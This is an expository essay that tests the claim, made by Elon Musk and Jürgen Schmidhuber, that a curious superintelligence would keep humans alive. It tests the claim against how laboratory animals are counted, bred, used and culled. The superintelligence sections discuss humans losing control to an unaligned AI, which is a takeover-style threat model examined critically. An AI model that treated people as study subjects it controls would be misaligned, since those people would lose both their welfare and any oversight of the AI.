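# Laboratory animals as a model of beings kept for scientific interest

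## Who says a superintelligence would keep humans in order to study them?

Some people predict that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought, would keep humans alive because it would find them interesting. Laboratory animals, which people breed or keep for research, testing or teaching, offer a way to test this prediction. Its best-known proponent is Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI. "I think to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity," he said in July 2023, in a live audio talk that Shin (2023) covered for Fortune in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a related prediction in 2017.

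Musk was responding to the worry that humans could not control a superintelligence. Earlier that month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike of OpenAI had written that nobody yet knew how to steer one, and that humans could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. According to Shin, Musk proposed building an AI whose purpose is to understand the universe, and he called a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" AI the safest kind. Such an AI, he argued, would find humanity more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together. People would then survive because the AI was curious about them, even if they had no power over it.

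How much humans would have to rely on a superintelligence's curiosity depends on its other goals. If it valued human welfare, its curiosity would be an added benefit. Musk hopes for both. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said he wanted AI to care about humanity and to want people to be happy, and he named curiosity and truth-seeking as the most important things for safety. Laboratory animals are useful evidence for the harder case, a superintelligence that is curious but unaligned, meaning that its goals do not include human welfare as humans understand it.

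### Musk's argument from lost information

Musk gave his fullest statement to Dwarkesh Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (5 February 2026). Patel asked why an AI that was good at physics would care about humans at all.

Musk argues that an AI whose mission is to understand the universe has to be curious about everything in it, including humanity, and that it can find out how humanity develops only if humanity continues. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that killing everyone would free only enough material for a very small number of robots and solar cells. The AI would lose "the information associated with humanity", including the chance to see what people turn into. He added that he loves Mars, but that it has a bunch of rocks and Earth is much more interesting.

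In Musk's argument, an AI keeps humans if what it could no longer learn without them is worth more to it than what it would gain by removing them. He devotes nearly all his effort to showing that this gain is close to zero, so that even mild curiosity would be reason enough to keep them.

Patel doubted the comparison with rocks, saying that humans may be more interesting than rocks but perhaps not as interesting as "the thing it could turn us into". Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity, and that a few more copies of the same robot would add almost nothing. That is a fair reply if the robots are identical, but it is much weaker if they vary. Patel went on to imagine an AI that makes a million kinds of robot, perhaps while also leaving humans on Earth. Musk's argument requires humanity to be more interesting than the best thing the AI could do with the same planet, which is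 much harder than being more interesting than Mars.

Musk said of his argument that "these things are only probabilities". He did not claim that an AI would necessarily keep to its mission, only that trying to give it one was better than not trying. He hardly hedged about control, and thought it foolish to assume that anyone could stay in charge of silicon intelligence if there were a million times more of it than biological intelligence. Patel summed up the position as one in which the AI "just keeps us around because we're interesting", and Musk answered that he was trying to be realistic.

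### Has he changed his mind since?

Musk has repeated the claim at least twice since February 2026, and has recently added a different kind of reason. In July he told The Economist that a truth-seeking and curious AI would "foster humanity". When his interviewer reminded him of an old remark that humans would at best be pet Labradors, he replied, "Well, Labradors are pretty happy creatures." He still put the risk from AI and robots above zero, but had decided to look on the bright side, partly because he saw no way to stop them.

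Musk next restated the idea on The Builders, a podcast by his biographer Walter Isaacson. According to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), Isaacson recorded the episode on 6 August and broadcast it on 20 October. Musk compared future humans to chimpanzees. He argued that people do not generally go into the forest to interfere with chimpanzees, and that a superintelligence may have just as little interest in ruling people. He also repeated that a curious AI would prefer to see humanity carry on and spread to other planets. As 新智元 reported it in *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩，未来所有钱和工作都将清零！* (2026), such an AI would want to protect humans to see what they can become.

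Indifference and curiosity are separate reasons for expecting to survive, and they do not fit together well. The chimpanzees in the forest are safe, so far as they are, because most people want nothing from them. But an AI that wanted to learn about humans would have a motive to watch them, and quite possibly to handle them, breed them and cut them open. The editors' notes to a translated transcript, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), combine the two reasons. They describe the AI observing people from a distance, like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, and also valuing human civilisation as a specimen of evolution. The wording is the editors', but it is a reasonable picture of what Musk's claim amounts to if both halves are true.

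Musk has also used other primates as a warning. In an interview that Axios published as *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he said that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into very small habitats, so that few mountain gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain. He uses the same facts in both versions of the comparison, but here he stresses how few apes people left and how little room they gave them, rather than that people let chimpanzees live. He doesn't mention laboratory chimpanzees in either version.

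In an interview that the magazine Tablet released on 1 December 2026, Musk gave a reason for keeping humans that is unrelated to curiosity. According to IBTimes UK, in *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), he doubted that a superintelligence would always be resilient enough to stay reliable, and suggested that humans, who cope well with conditions on Earth, could act as a safeguard if digital systems failed. Another remark in the interview is hard to reconcile with the older claim about curiosity. Discussing why aliens have not made contact, Musk allowed that people may be too primitive to interest more advanced forms of life, according to Ведомости, in *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026). He was speaking only of aliens and offered this as one possibility among others. Still, if a gap in development can make humans boring to aliens, it is not obvious why a superintelligence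 would find them fascinating.

### Schmidhuber's version

Since 1990, Schmidhuber has worked on what he calls artificial curiosity, in which AIs set their own goals, invent experiments and get rewards for solving problems they could not solve before. He expects smarter-than-human AIs to have this curiosity and to be curious about their makers. "They will be very interested in us," he said in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), and he expected them to be interested in their own origins too.

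He said the AIs will be "super interested in us" only as long as they do not understand life and civilisation. In the long run, he expects them to care more about their own kind and to leave for space, where there is vastly more sunlight to use. In his essay for a conference in Berlin, Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he similarly predicts that some AIs will stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it, and that most will be drawn to the opportunities for robots and software beyond Earth. He does not say in either text that curiosity would lead AIs to protect life.

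When The Hindu asked whether humans could go extinct like the Neanderthals, he said no and pointed to frogs. People are much smarter than frogs but don't want to exterminate them, he said, and there are lots of frogs. He also conceded that people have accidentally exterminated many species, some of which they never knew existed. That is a large concession, because an AI transforming the solar system could do a lot of accidental harm.

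Another passage in the interview is relevant, although Schmidhuber used it to explain how an AI might learn ethics. Adults let children play, be curious and explore the world, he said, but punish them when they burn ants with a lens. The child presumably burns the ants to see what happens, not out of hatred, and stops because somebody bigger objects.

### Two kinds of interest

Interest in a thing can be for its own sake, or it can be instrumental, when knowing about the thing serves some other goal. A toxicologist who gives rats a chemical to set a safe dose for people has an instrumental interest in rats. A zoologist who simply wants to know how wild rats live has an interest in knowledge for its own sake. Musk and Schmidhuber both rely mainly on interest for its own sake, since the AIs they describe seek understanding without needing a further use for it.

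A defender of the claim could object that laboratories are a poor test of it, because most people who experiment on mice are not especially curious about mice. They want to learn about human disease, and they use the mouse as a model organism, a species studied as a stand-in for others. The objection has some force, but some researchers use animals to answer questions that have no application in view, so one can ask whether their animals fare any better.

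Wanting to know about something, even for its own sake, is different from caring about it. Someone with no medical purpose may want to learn how a frog's heart works and cut the frog open to find out. Curiosity gives a keeper a reason to protect what they study only if they can learn more from it alive, free, or healthy. That is sometimes true, and the history of research can help settle whether it usually is.

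### Why laboratory animals are the closest case

People keep animals mostly for reasons other than learning, such as company or meat. Musk's Labrador is a poor guide to how a keeper motivated only by curiosity would behave, because people are fond of Labradors. Wild chimpanzees are also a poor guide, because nobody keeps them. Laboratory animals are the largest group of beings that a more powerful species keeps in order to learn from them. Their keepers make extensive written records. They also decide where the animals live, whether they breed and when they die, much as a superintelligence could decide these things for humans.

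Laboratory animals are only one example, with one kind of keeper, but one example is enough to refute a general rule. If curious, intelligent and mostly decent people do certain things to the animals they study, then curiosity and intelligence do not by themselves prevent those things. We cannot infer from it how likely a superintelligence would be to do the same, because a superintelligence would differ from a human researcher in ways that matter.

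Some of the differences make the comparison too hopeful. Human researchers often feel sympathy for their animals, and so do the voters and donors who support the research. An unaligned superintelligence by definition has no concern for human welfare, so humans could not count on such sympathy. Other differences could go either way. Much animal research exists because people want medicines for their own bodies, which resemble those of mice. An AI has no such body, so it would lack a common motive for making its subjects ill, but also for keeping subjects at all. People use live animals partly because they cannot yet calculate what a drug will do inside one, and a superintelligence might be able to. Humans can also describe their experience in words and refuse to cooperate, and it is hard to say whether a curious keeper would find that useful or a nuisance.

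### Five questions

The statement that a superintelligence "would keep humans" is too vague to check as it stands, but one can check it by splitting it into five questions about how a keeper treats the beings it studies.

Musk's argument concerns humanity as a whole, which the AI either eliminates or lets continue. But a species can continue for centuries while its keepers kill most of its members. People who ask whether humans would survive usually want to know about particular people too. An argument about lost information does not obviously cover them, because the AI would lose little information about humanity if any one person died.

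Musk wants humanity to grow and settle other planets, but his reply to Patel also gives a superintelligence a reason to keep fewer humans. If extra copies of a robot are dull because they resemble existing robots, then the eight-billionth human is presumably less interesting than the first thousand. A superintelligence that wanted to study a whole civilisation might need to keep all of it, but a superintelligence with narrower questions could manage with a sample.

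Musk says a superintelligence would "foster" humanity, and speaks of seeing it "grow and prosper". Shin, in her report on the 2023 talk, thought instead of Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer that has wiped out humanity keeps five survivors and tortures them for entertainment or revenge. Her point was that a superintelligence might well find people interesting and that this could still be bad for them. Ellison's computer is cruel, but a curious AI need not be. The practical question is how a keeper behaves when good treatment costs money or spoils the data.

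Schmidhuber expects AIs to be interested in humans until they understand them. Musk seems to think that humanity would keep supplying something new, because the AI would want to see how it develops. But while speculating on the Dwarkesh Podcast that our world is a simulation, he argued that its operators would do what people do with their own simulations: "We terminate the boring simulation." If humans are kept alive only because they interest an AI, they have to go on interesting it, and they do not decide what it finds interesting.

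Musk has said openly that humans would not be in charge. *Elon Musk says 'people will find ways to be happy'*, in Hindustan Times, reports that he joked to Isaacson, "I hope AI is nice to us," and, when asked what people should do about it now, suggested putting fewer dystopian AI scenes on the internet. Laboratory animals cannot object in any form that a court or a committee would recognise. People object on their behalf, and these people belong to the same species as the experimenters, vote in the same elections and can pass laws that bind the experimenters. Humans held by a superintelligence could state their own objections, but they would need someone with power over it, or at least some influence on it, to act on those objections.

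## How many animals are kept for research, and why these species?

Nobody has counted all the world's laboratory animals. Some governments publish yearly totals, but they count different things, and the United States leaves out most of its animals. The latest official figures for Great Britain are in *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026), published by the Home Office, the ministry that licenses animal research there. Those for the EU and Norway are in the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026). The US figures are in the *Annual Report Summary* (2026) of the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture.

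| Place and period | What the total covers | Total | Mice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, 2025 | Procedures, including the breeding of genetically altered animals | 2.54 million | about 1.8 million | Home Office |
| EU and Norway, 2023 | Animals in their first use | 7.97 million | 3.56 million | European Commission |
| United States, fiscal year 2025 | Animals of the species that the law covers, in use or in reserve | 751,355 | almost all excluded | APHIS |

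The figure for British mice is a calculation from the Home Office's percentages.

### What the totals leave out

In British law, a procedure is any use of an animal for science or teaching that may hurt it at least as much as a needle prick. Some animals go through more than one, so there are slightly more procedures than animals. In 2025, 1.32 million procedures (52%) were experiments. The other 1.22 million (48%) were done only to create or breed genetically altered animals, whose genes carry mutations or engineered changes.

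The Home Office's *User guide to annual statistics of scientific procedures on living animals* explains that the total omits genetically normal animals bred for research but never used, larvae that cannot yet feed themselves, and wild rodents in field trials of rat poison. The law covers only vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, so the fruit flies and roundworms common in genetics laboratories are not counted.

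The European Commission separately counts animals used only to create or maintain genetically altered lines, so its figure of 7.97 million animals is most comparable to Britain's 1.32 million experiments, not the British total of 2.54 million. Repeat uses of the same animals bring the European total to 8.08 million uses.

The APHIS total is much smaller because the Animal Welfare Act, the US law behind its figures, excludes fish and purpose-bred mice and rats. Mice, rats and fish make up about 87% of the European total. The largest groups in the American table are guinea pigs (125,169), rabbits (108,741) and primates (106,430). American facilities reported 3,642 house mice in 2025, fewer than the 6,661 naked mole-rats they reported. The American total also includes 121,381 animals that facilities held but did not use, which leaves about 630,000 that were used.

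The APHIS count also leaves out farm animals used in research on food and fibre. APHIS's *Research Facility Annual Usage Summary Report* explains that the agency removes the fish reported by the department's own laboratories. Some other laboratories report fish voluntarily. Rise for Animals, a campaign group, found that adding even a partial count of fish raises the 2025 total from just under 860,000 animals to over 1.9 million. The group's starting figure is higher than APHIS's, so the two tallies must also differ in some other way.

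### Estimating the missing American rodents

In *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories* (2021), the veterinarian Larry Carbone tried to fill the largest gap. He asked the 30 institutions that receive the most money from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, for the rat and mouse numbers they send to a private accreditation body. Sixteen supplied them. Together they had used 5.56 million rats and mice in a year, nearly all of them mice, and 39,024 mammals of species covered by the Animal Welfare Act. Rats and mice were thus 99.3% of the total, or about 142 for every covered mammal. Carbone applied this proportion to the 780,070 covered mammals that American facilities used in 2017–18 and estimated that they used 111.5 million rats and mice a year.

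If C is the number of covered mammals and p is the rodents' share of all mammals, the number of rodents is C × p / (1 − p). This estimate is very sensitive to small errors in p. Raising p from 99.3% to 99.6% increases it from 111 million to 195 million. The lowest share in the sample, 97.3%, gives about 28 million, although Carbone puts the bottom of his range at 21 million.

Bailoo, Panicker and Bennett (2021), in *#FactCheckNeeded*, objected that 16 institutions are less than 2% of American research facilities and that none is a private company. They calculated that seven private facilities had just over a quarter of covered animals in 2018. A firm that develops veterinary medicines might use many guinea pigs and relatively few mice. The National Association for Biomedical Research, an American lobby group, called the figure a huge overestimate, according to EARA's *US rodent numbers row*.

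The sampling objection is sound, and German figures that Carbone himself cites support it. In Germany, rats and mice were 97.9% of the mammals in basic research but only 76.3% in regulatory testing and routine production. But the objection lowers the estimate less than one might expect. If the seven private facilities used rodents in the German regulatory proportion, about three for each covered mammal instead of 142, the American total would fall by about a quarter, to roughly 84 million. For the total to fall to about 20 million, most of the other facilities outside the sample would have to differ from the sample in the same way.

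Taylor and Alvarez reached a far lower American figure, 14.6 million animals of all kinds, in their 2019 estimate of animal use worldwide in 2015. According to Carbone, they started from the EU's definitions, took the proportions of species in countries with better records, and adjusted them using the number of scientific publications by species and country. Carbone thinks the figure is too low, because the 16 institutions he studied alone reported 5.6 million rodents while using only 5% of the covered mammals.

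Part of the gap may come from what counts as use. The reports Carbone collected can include breeding animals and mice that staff killed because they had the wrong genes, and he concedes that his estimate is too high on a narrow definition. He says it could also be too low, because some institutions count cages and multiply by about three, the number of mice in a cage on a given day. In his experience, about ten mice pass through a cage in a year. The true figure is probably in the tens of millions and could be above a hundred million.

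### What makes a species a good model

Researchers who study a model organism expect much of what they learn to hold for other species because of common descent. Mice and people inherited most of their genes and organs from the same ancestors, so a chemical that damages a mouse's liver may well damage a human one. This inference can fail, and critics such as Loki, in *The Lab Mouse Paradox*, argue that laboratory rodents represent people badly. But researchers often accept a less similar species because it is easier to work with.

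Mice are small enough to live several to a cage, and feeding and housing them costs far less than keeping dogs or monkeys. A pregnancy lasts about three weeks and the young can breed at around two months, so a scientist can follow a gene through several generations in a year. Breeders can also produce mice that are almost genetically identical, which makes it easier to attribute a difference between two groups to the treatment. Zebrafish embryos are transparent and grow outside the mother, so researchers can watch the organs form under a microscope.

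Researchers use mice partly because of the animal's biology and partly because thousands of laboratories have already worked on them. A newcomer who chooses mice can buy standard strains and compare results with decades of published data. Someone who chose voles would have to repeat much of that earlier work.

The law also affects which species are used. British researchers who want to use cats, dogs, horses or primates must show that no other species would do, and in 2025 these animals accounted for about 1% of experiments. In the United States, using more of the species covered by the Animal Welfare Act brings more government inspection. Carbone says from his own experience that scientists and administrators know this and would prefer to avoid the extra inspection, but he has no data on how much this affects their choice of species.

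These reasons have little to do with how interesting an animal is. In fiscal year 2025, American facilities reported 48 elephants, 13 beluga whales, six echidnas and three star-nosed moles to APHIS. A person looking for the most remarkable mammal would be more likely to choose one of these than a guinea pig. They are also rare, expensive or hard to keep, so the low numbers do not prove that scientists find them dull. None of them was in the columns for painful procedures. This gives some support to the hope that curiosity leads to gentle treatment, though an elephant would be hard to treat like a guinea pig anyway.

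### Are the animals stand-ins for humans?

Governments sort experiments by purpose, which helps show whom the research is about. Basic research studies how living things work. Applied research looks for ways to prevent or treat disease, and regulatory testing meets legal requirements, such as showing that a medicine is safe. In Great Britain, 54% of experiments in 2025 were basic research, 26% applied research and 19% regulatory testing. In the EU and Norway in 2023, the shares were 34.4%, 36.7% and 13%.

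More than half of all experiments in Britain, and 70% of those on mice, had knowledge as their immediate goal. But scientists can seek knowledge for its own sake without being curious about the animals they use. The leading subjects of British basic research were the nervous system (24%), the immune system (20%) and cancer (14%), none of which is unique to mice.

The European Commission classed 64.4% of research uses as centred on humans and 34.4% as centred on animals. Mice made up 81.3% of the human-centred uses, fish (particularly zebrafish) 9.5% and rats 6.6%. The division is rough because the Commission treats most basic research as human-centred by default. A study of how a zebrafish's heart forms would count as human-centred even if the biologist was interested only in zebrafish. The share of uses in which animals stand in for humans may therefore be lower than 64.4%, but the published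 figures do not show by how much.

Even animal-centred research is mostly practical. Studies of animal diseases, nutrition and welfare account for 86% of it, and fish make up 81.7% of the animals. Salmon, trout and their close relatives were the second most used group in the EU and Norway in 2023, after mice, and much of this work presumably serves fish farming. Research on animal behaviour and animal biology, the category closest to an interest in animals for their own sake, had 270,037 uses, about 3% of all uses that year.

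Regulatory testing has the least to do with curiosity. Rats were the most common species in British regulatory tests, and 96% of those rats were used to test toxicity or other aspects of safety. Manufacturers that supply fertility clinics also test thousands of devices a year on mouse embryos, as a substitute for human ones. *From mouse embryo assay to bovine embryo assay* argues that cow embryos would be more ethical and scientifically better. If manufacturers switched, they would no longer need the mice, even if there were still much to learn about them.

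Some animals are useful in research without serving as models for another species. British laboratories carried out 12,101 experimental procedures on horses in 2025 but used only 100 horses and other equids for the first time. They used horses mainly to make blood products for laboratories, and one horse can supply blood repeatedly. Local industry also affects which animals researchers use. In New Zealand, where farming is a large part of the economy, the anti-vivisection society NZAVS lists 69,579 cattle and 58,016 sheep in research, testing and teaching in 2025, compared with 45,553 mice.

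### What this means for humans

People keep the most animals where they are useful, and by far the largest group is useful because their bodies resemble human bodies. A superintelligence would not have a body like ours, but it could still use some humans as stand-ins for others. That would give it a reason to keep humans only if it already wanted to know about them or do something for them.

It might also use humans as a model for other purposes. If it expected to meet other evolved, language-using species, for example, it might study people to predict how those species would behave. Humans would then be in much the same position as mice, used only as long as nothing else did the job better or with fewer resources. Their numbers would depend on how many the research required.

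A superintelligence might instead want to know about humans for their own sake, as Musk expects. The animals that come closest to being studied for that reason are a small minority in the official figures, but a species can be rare in research without dying out. Most elephants live outside laboratories, and their survival does not depend on how many elephants scientists need. If a superintelligence needed only a sample of people, the survival of the rest would likewise depend on something other than its curiosity.

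## How are laboratory animals bred, and why are so many never used?

Researchers usually want animals of the same strain and age, often of the same sex, and increasingly with the same engineered genes. Breeders produce them by choosing which animals mate, and some of the necessary crosses yield far more unsuitable animals than suitable ones. In 2022, breeders and laboratories in the EU and Norway killed 9.57 million animals bred for research but never used in a procedure, according to the European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024). Researchers there used 8.39 million animals for the first time that year.

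Under EU law, researchers may use certain listed species only if the animals were bred for research, unless the authorities grant an exception. Many laboratories breed their own animals. Of the 3,487 establishments that used animals in 2022, 1,328 also bred them, and another 667 only bred or supplied animals for others.

### How breeders make an inbred strain

An inbred strain is a line that breeders have mated brother to sister for at least 20 generations. A mouse has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and in a wild mouse the two often differ. When a brother mates with a sister, a pup can inherit the same ancestral copy through both parents. Once every mouse in the line has only one version of a gene, only a mutation can introduce another as long as the line is bred within itself.

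Geneticists measure this with the inbreeding coefficient, F, the probability that a pup's two copies of a gene both descend from a single copy in an ancestor. For brother-sister mating, the value in generation t depends on the two generations before it:

F(t) = (1 + 2F(t−1) + F(t−2)) / 4

The formula follows from tracing a pup's two copies of a gene back to its grandparents. Its parents are siblings, so it has only two grandparents, and half the time both copies come from the same one. When they do, there is a one-half chance that they are the same copy. Otherwise they are that grandparent's two separate copies, which match by descent with probability F(t−2). The other half of the time, one copy comes from each grandparent, and the chance of a match is F(t−1), because each of the pup's parents also received one copy from each grandparent. Adding these cases gives ½ × (1 + F(t−2))/2 + ½ ×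 F(t−1), which simplifies to the formula.

If the original pair are unrelated, the inbreeding coefficient (F) is 0.25 after one generation of brother-sister mating, 0.375 after two and 0.5 after three. It reaches about 0.886 after ten generations and 0.986 after 20. From then on, each generation removes about 19% of the remaining variation, so F never quite reaches 1.

The formula leaves out mutation and assumes that inbred pups survive as well as others. But inbreeding exposes harmful versions of genes that a healthy second copy would have masked, and many lines become infertile and die out. The surviving lines carry whichever versions they happened to inherit.

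Mice of a finished strain are almost as genetically alike as identical twins, and a breeder can keep producing them for decades. Their similarity makes treatments easier to compare. The mice also accept tissue grafts from one another, which made early inbred strains valuable for research on transplanted tumours.

Musk told Patel that a few more copies of the same robot would add almost nothing. Researchers who compare treatments, however, need many nearly identical mice, and they pay breeders to remove genetic variation. Geneticists sometimes want variation to help them find the genes behind a trait, so they have crossed eight inbred strains to create the Diversity Outbred stock, in which every mouse is genetically different. A curious keeper could likewise want uniform subjects for one question and varied subjects for another, and would control their breeding in both cases.

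### C57BL/6 and the Jackson Laboratory

The most widely used inbred mouse is C57BL/6, a black mouse often called "Black 6". The American geneticist Clarence Cook Little, who had started the first inbred mouse strain in 1909, began the C57 line in 1921. He used mice from the stock of Abbie Lathrop, a Massachusetts breeder who had sold mice to pet owners and later to scientists. The name comes from his records and stands for female 57, black offspring and subline 6.

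In 1929 Little founded the Jackson Laboratory in Bar Harbor, Maine, to study the genetics of cancer, with money from Detroit car manufacturers. The Depression soon cut into those donations, and the laboratory began selling mice to other scientists. In 1947 a wildfire destroyed most of its buildings and killed nearly all of its mice. Researchers who had received mice from Bar Harbor sent some back, and the laboratory rebuilt its strains from them.

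In 2002 an international consortium published a draft of the mouse genome, using a C57BL/6 mouse from the Jackson Laboratory. Scientists now often treat this strain as the standard mouse, but these mice gradually lose their hearing, starting with high-pitched sounds, because of a gene variant that many other strains lack. Separate colonies of the strain have also become genetically different. The Jackson Laboratory's mice lack part of a gene called *Nnt*, which affects how they release insulin, while the related mice that the US National Institutes of Health has kept since 1951 have the whole gene. A diabetes researcher who mixes the two may mistake an inherited difference for the effect of a treatment.

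### How researchers make and keep altered lines

Since the early 1980s researchers have been able to inject DNA into a fertilised mouse egg, where it inserts at a random place in the genome. By the end of that decade they could change a chosen gene by altering it in embryonic stem cells, putting those cells into an early embryo, and breeding from the offspring whose eggs or sperm came from the altered cells. Many laboratories now use CRISPR-Cas9, an enzyme system that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, directly in the fertilised egg. The resulting pup's cells may carry different edits, so breeders mate it with normal mice and test the descendants until they have a stable line.

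Female mice breed well for less than a year, so staff have to replace the parents in each line about twice a year, even when nobody is experimenting on it. In Britain in 2025, 85% of the procedures for creating and breeding genetically altered animals maintained existing lines, and the rest created new ones, according to the Home Office.

Staff also have to find out which genes each pup inherited. The European Commission collected data on how laboratories tested about 6 million animals and classed about 80% of the tests as non-invasive. Most of these used the piece of ear that staff punch out anyway to mark a mouse. About one in six of the tests that used tissue from marking used the tip of a toe.

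When losing a gene everywhere would kill the embryo, researchers can use a method called Cre-lox to switch it off in one organ only. The method requires crossing two lines of mice. In one line, the gene is flanked by short DNA sequences named loxP. The other line makes an enzyme, Cre, that cuts at these sequences in a particular type of cell, such as liver cells. Only offspring that inherit both alterations lose the gene in the liver.

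Many altered lines are designed to develop a disease. In the 1980s Harvard researchers gave mice a cancer-causing gene, and in 1988 the US government granted a patent on the result, the OncoMouse. R6/2 mice, which carry part of the human gene for Huntington's disease, develop tremors, lose weight and usually die by about four months of age, less than half an ordinary laboratory mouse's lifespan. PetBook's *Number of Test Animals in 2024 at Lowest Level in Years* (2025), an account of the official German figures, reports that the alteration demonstrably harmed about 25% of the altered animals used in experiments, up from about 23% the year before.

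If a disease appears only in mice with two altered copies of a gene, breeders can mate carriers, which have one altered copy and stay healthy. On average, only a quarter of the pups have the disease, while half are carriers and a quarter are normal. This method reduces suffering among the breeding animals but produces more mice that nobody needs.

### Germ-free and pathogen-free colonies

An infection can spoil an experiment by changing how an animal's immune system responds, so most breeders supply mice free of specified pathogens. This means that regular tests for a list of viruses, bacteria and parasites have found none of them. To rid a line of infection, a breeder transfers its embryos to a healthy foster mother, or delivers the pups by caesarean section shortly before they are due and has a healthy foster mother nurse them. Staff then give the colony filtered air and sterilised food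 and bedding.

Breeders also check for infections with sentinels, mice that they house on dirty bedding from other cages and later test. The European Commission normally leaves sentinels out of its annual statistics on animal use. If an infection gets in, the breeder may kill the whole colony and start again from clean embryos.

Germ-free mice carry no known microbes. They live in sealed plastic isolators that staff reach into through built-in gloves, and everything that enters, including the air, is sterile. Without gut bacteria, their immune systems develop poorly and they need extra vitamins in their food. Researchers give them chosen bacteria to see what each kind does. Breeders shape these mice as much as they shape genetically altered ones, and most germ-free mice would soon catch an infection outside the isolator.

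### The arithmetic of surplus

Suppose a researcher needs mice in which both copies of two genes are altered, and the genes are on different chromosomes. Each parent carries one altered and one normal copy of each gene. A pup has a 1/4 chance of inheriting two altered copies of the first gene and the same chance for the second, so its chance of inheriting all four is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Producing twenty such mice requires about 320 births, or about 640 if the researcher can use only one sex.

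These are averages, so a researcher who wants to be 95% sure of getting 20 suitable mice, of either sex, has to plan for about 440 births. Each additional gene that must be altered in both copies quadruples the average number of births needed, bringing it to 1,280 for three genes.

Of the 320 pups, 300 are unsuitable. About 20 of these have no altered copies and can serve as a comparison group. Another 80 have the same genes as their parents, and a few of them can replace the parents as breeders. The breeder has no use for most of the rest, including healthy ones. An unaligned superintelligence that wanted humans with a particular combination of genes would face the same odds, unless it could choose among embryos before birth.

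Breeders can reduce the number of births needed if the double-altered mice are healthy and fertile. Mating two of them produces only double-altered pups. Mating one with a double carrier produces double-altered pups in a quarter of births, so getting 20 takes about 80 births instead of 320. Breeders can rarely do this when the alterations cause serious disease.

Genes explain only some of the unused animals. Laboratories order mice irregularly, but a colony has to keep breeding, so some animals grow too old to use before anyone orders them. The EU's figures on unused animals also include worn-out breeding animals, sick animals, and animals that staff killed to protect the health of a colony.

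Defenders and opponents of animal research disagree about how much of this is avoidable. Tierversuche verstehen, a German initiative of scientists that defends animal research, argues that breeding animals with new genetic traits unavoidably produces some that nobody can use. It calls them *nicht verwendbar* (unusable), while the government's statisticians call them *nicht verwendet* (unused). The campaign group Doctors Against Animal Experiments says in *Animal experimentation statistics* that laboratories kill these animals mostly for purely economic reasons.

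Inheritance determines what share of a litter will be unsuitable, but people decide whether to kill those pups. Mice can live for two years or more, and keeping them takes cage space and staff time. People also choose which animals to cross, how many litters to breed and whether to use both sexes.

### How many surplus animals are there?

Every five years, EU countries report to the Commission how many laboratory animals went unused in a single year. The figures come from records that breeders and laboratories must keep of the animals they breed and the animals that die or that they kill. For 2017, the first year covered, the total was 12,597,816, according to a European Parliament summary. The European Commission (2020) noted that the legal standards of care cover these animals throughout their lives, even if nobody uses them.

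The 2022 total is much smaller largely because the United Kingdom, which reported over 3 million of the animals in 2017, had left the EU. Excluding the United Kingdom and Norway, which first reported in 2022, the total hardly changed, although its make-up did.

| Animals bred and killed without use, EU excluding the UK and Norway | 2017 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional animals | 4,939,269 | 3,491,678 | −29% |
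| Normal offspring from creating new altered lines | 470,653 | 185,515 | −60% |
| Animals from maintaining existing altered lines | 4,134,305 | 5,879,507 | +42% |
| Total | 9,544,227 | 9,556,700 | +0.1% |

The figures are from the European Commission, which noted that countries had interpreted the reporting rules differently in the past. The falls and the rise almost cancel out, so some of the change may come from countries putting the same kinds of animals in different categories.

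A change in testing methods may also have raised the surplus total. If a laboratory tests a pup by cutting off the tip of its tail, the pup usually belongs in the annual statistics on procedures. If the laboratory instead uses leftover ear tissue, which is gentler, and then kills the pup, the pup belongs among the unused animals. Switching to ear tissue would therefore raise the surplus total even if no more pups were born.

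The Commission also counts animals as unused if staff killed them for their organs or tissues, although researchers did use their bodies. In 2022 there were 1.66 million of these, 17% of all animals counted as unused. Without them, the count is 7.9 million, slightly below the 8.39 million animals used in procedures.

Surplus varies widely between species. In 2022, 7.69 million mice went unused, nearly twice the 4.01 million used for the first time. The ratio was about the same for zebrafish and about 0.8 for rats, while only 304 dogs went unused, compared with 8,709 used for the first time. The figure for dogs may be too low because the Commission's data leave out any surplus at breeders outside Europe. Some difference is still likely, because mice and zebrafish are the species researchers most often alter genetically, and a mouse costs far less to replace than a dog.

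### Germany's falling numbers

Germany has published its own count of unused laboratory animals every year since 2021. Laboratories there left 1,373,173 animals unused in 2023, of which 85.6% were mice and 12.4% were fish, according to *Nicht verwendete, getötete Tiere 2023* (2024) by the BfR, the federal institute that compiles the figures. Doctors Against Animal Experiments calculated that 78% of the unused animals were genetically modified. Germany separately counted another 671,958 animals killed for their organs or tissues.

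The number of unused animals fell by 31% in 2022 and 22% in 2023, according to the BfR's *Entwicklung der Tierzahlen seit 2020* (2024), and by another 19% in 2024, to 1,109,100. These figures imply a 2021 total of about 2.6 million, so the number more than halved in three years.

Fewer experiments explain only part of the fall in the surplus. In 2024 the number of animals used in experiments fell by 9%, about half as fast as the surplus, according to the BfR's *Less than two million laboratory animals for the first time*. Its later study, *Sinkende Versuchstierzahlen in Deutschland* (2026), concluded that the fall in animal use very probably had several causes, and called for more reliable data. Doctors Against Animal Experiments asks how laboratories could cut the surplus so far so quickly, and whether they had taken the problem seriously before. Much of the earlier surplus was avoidable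 if breeders really did halve it in three years, but if reporting changed instead, the older figures are a poor baseline.

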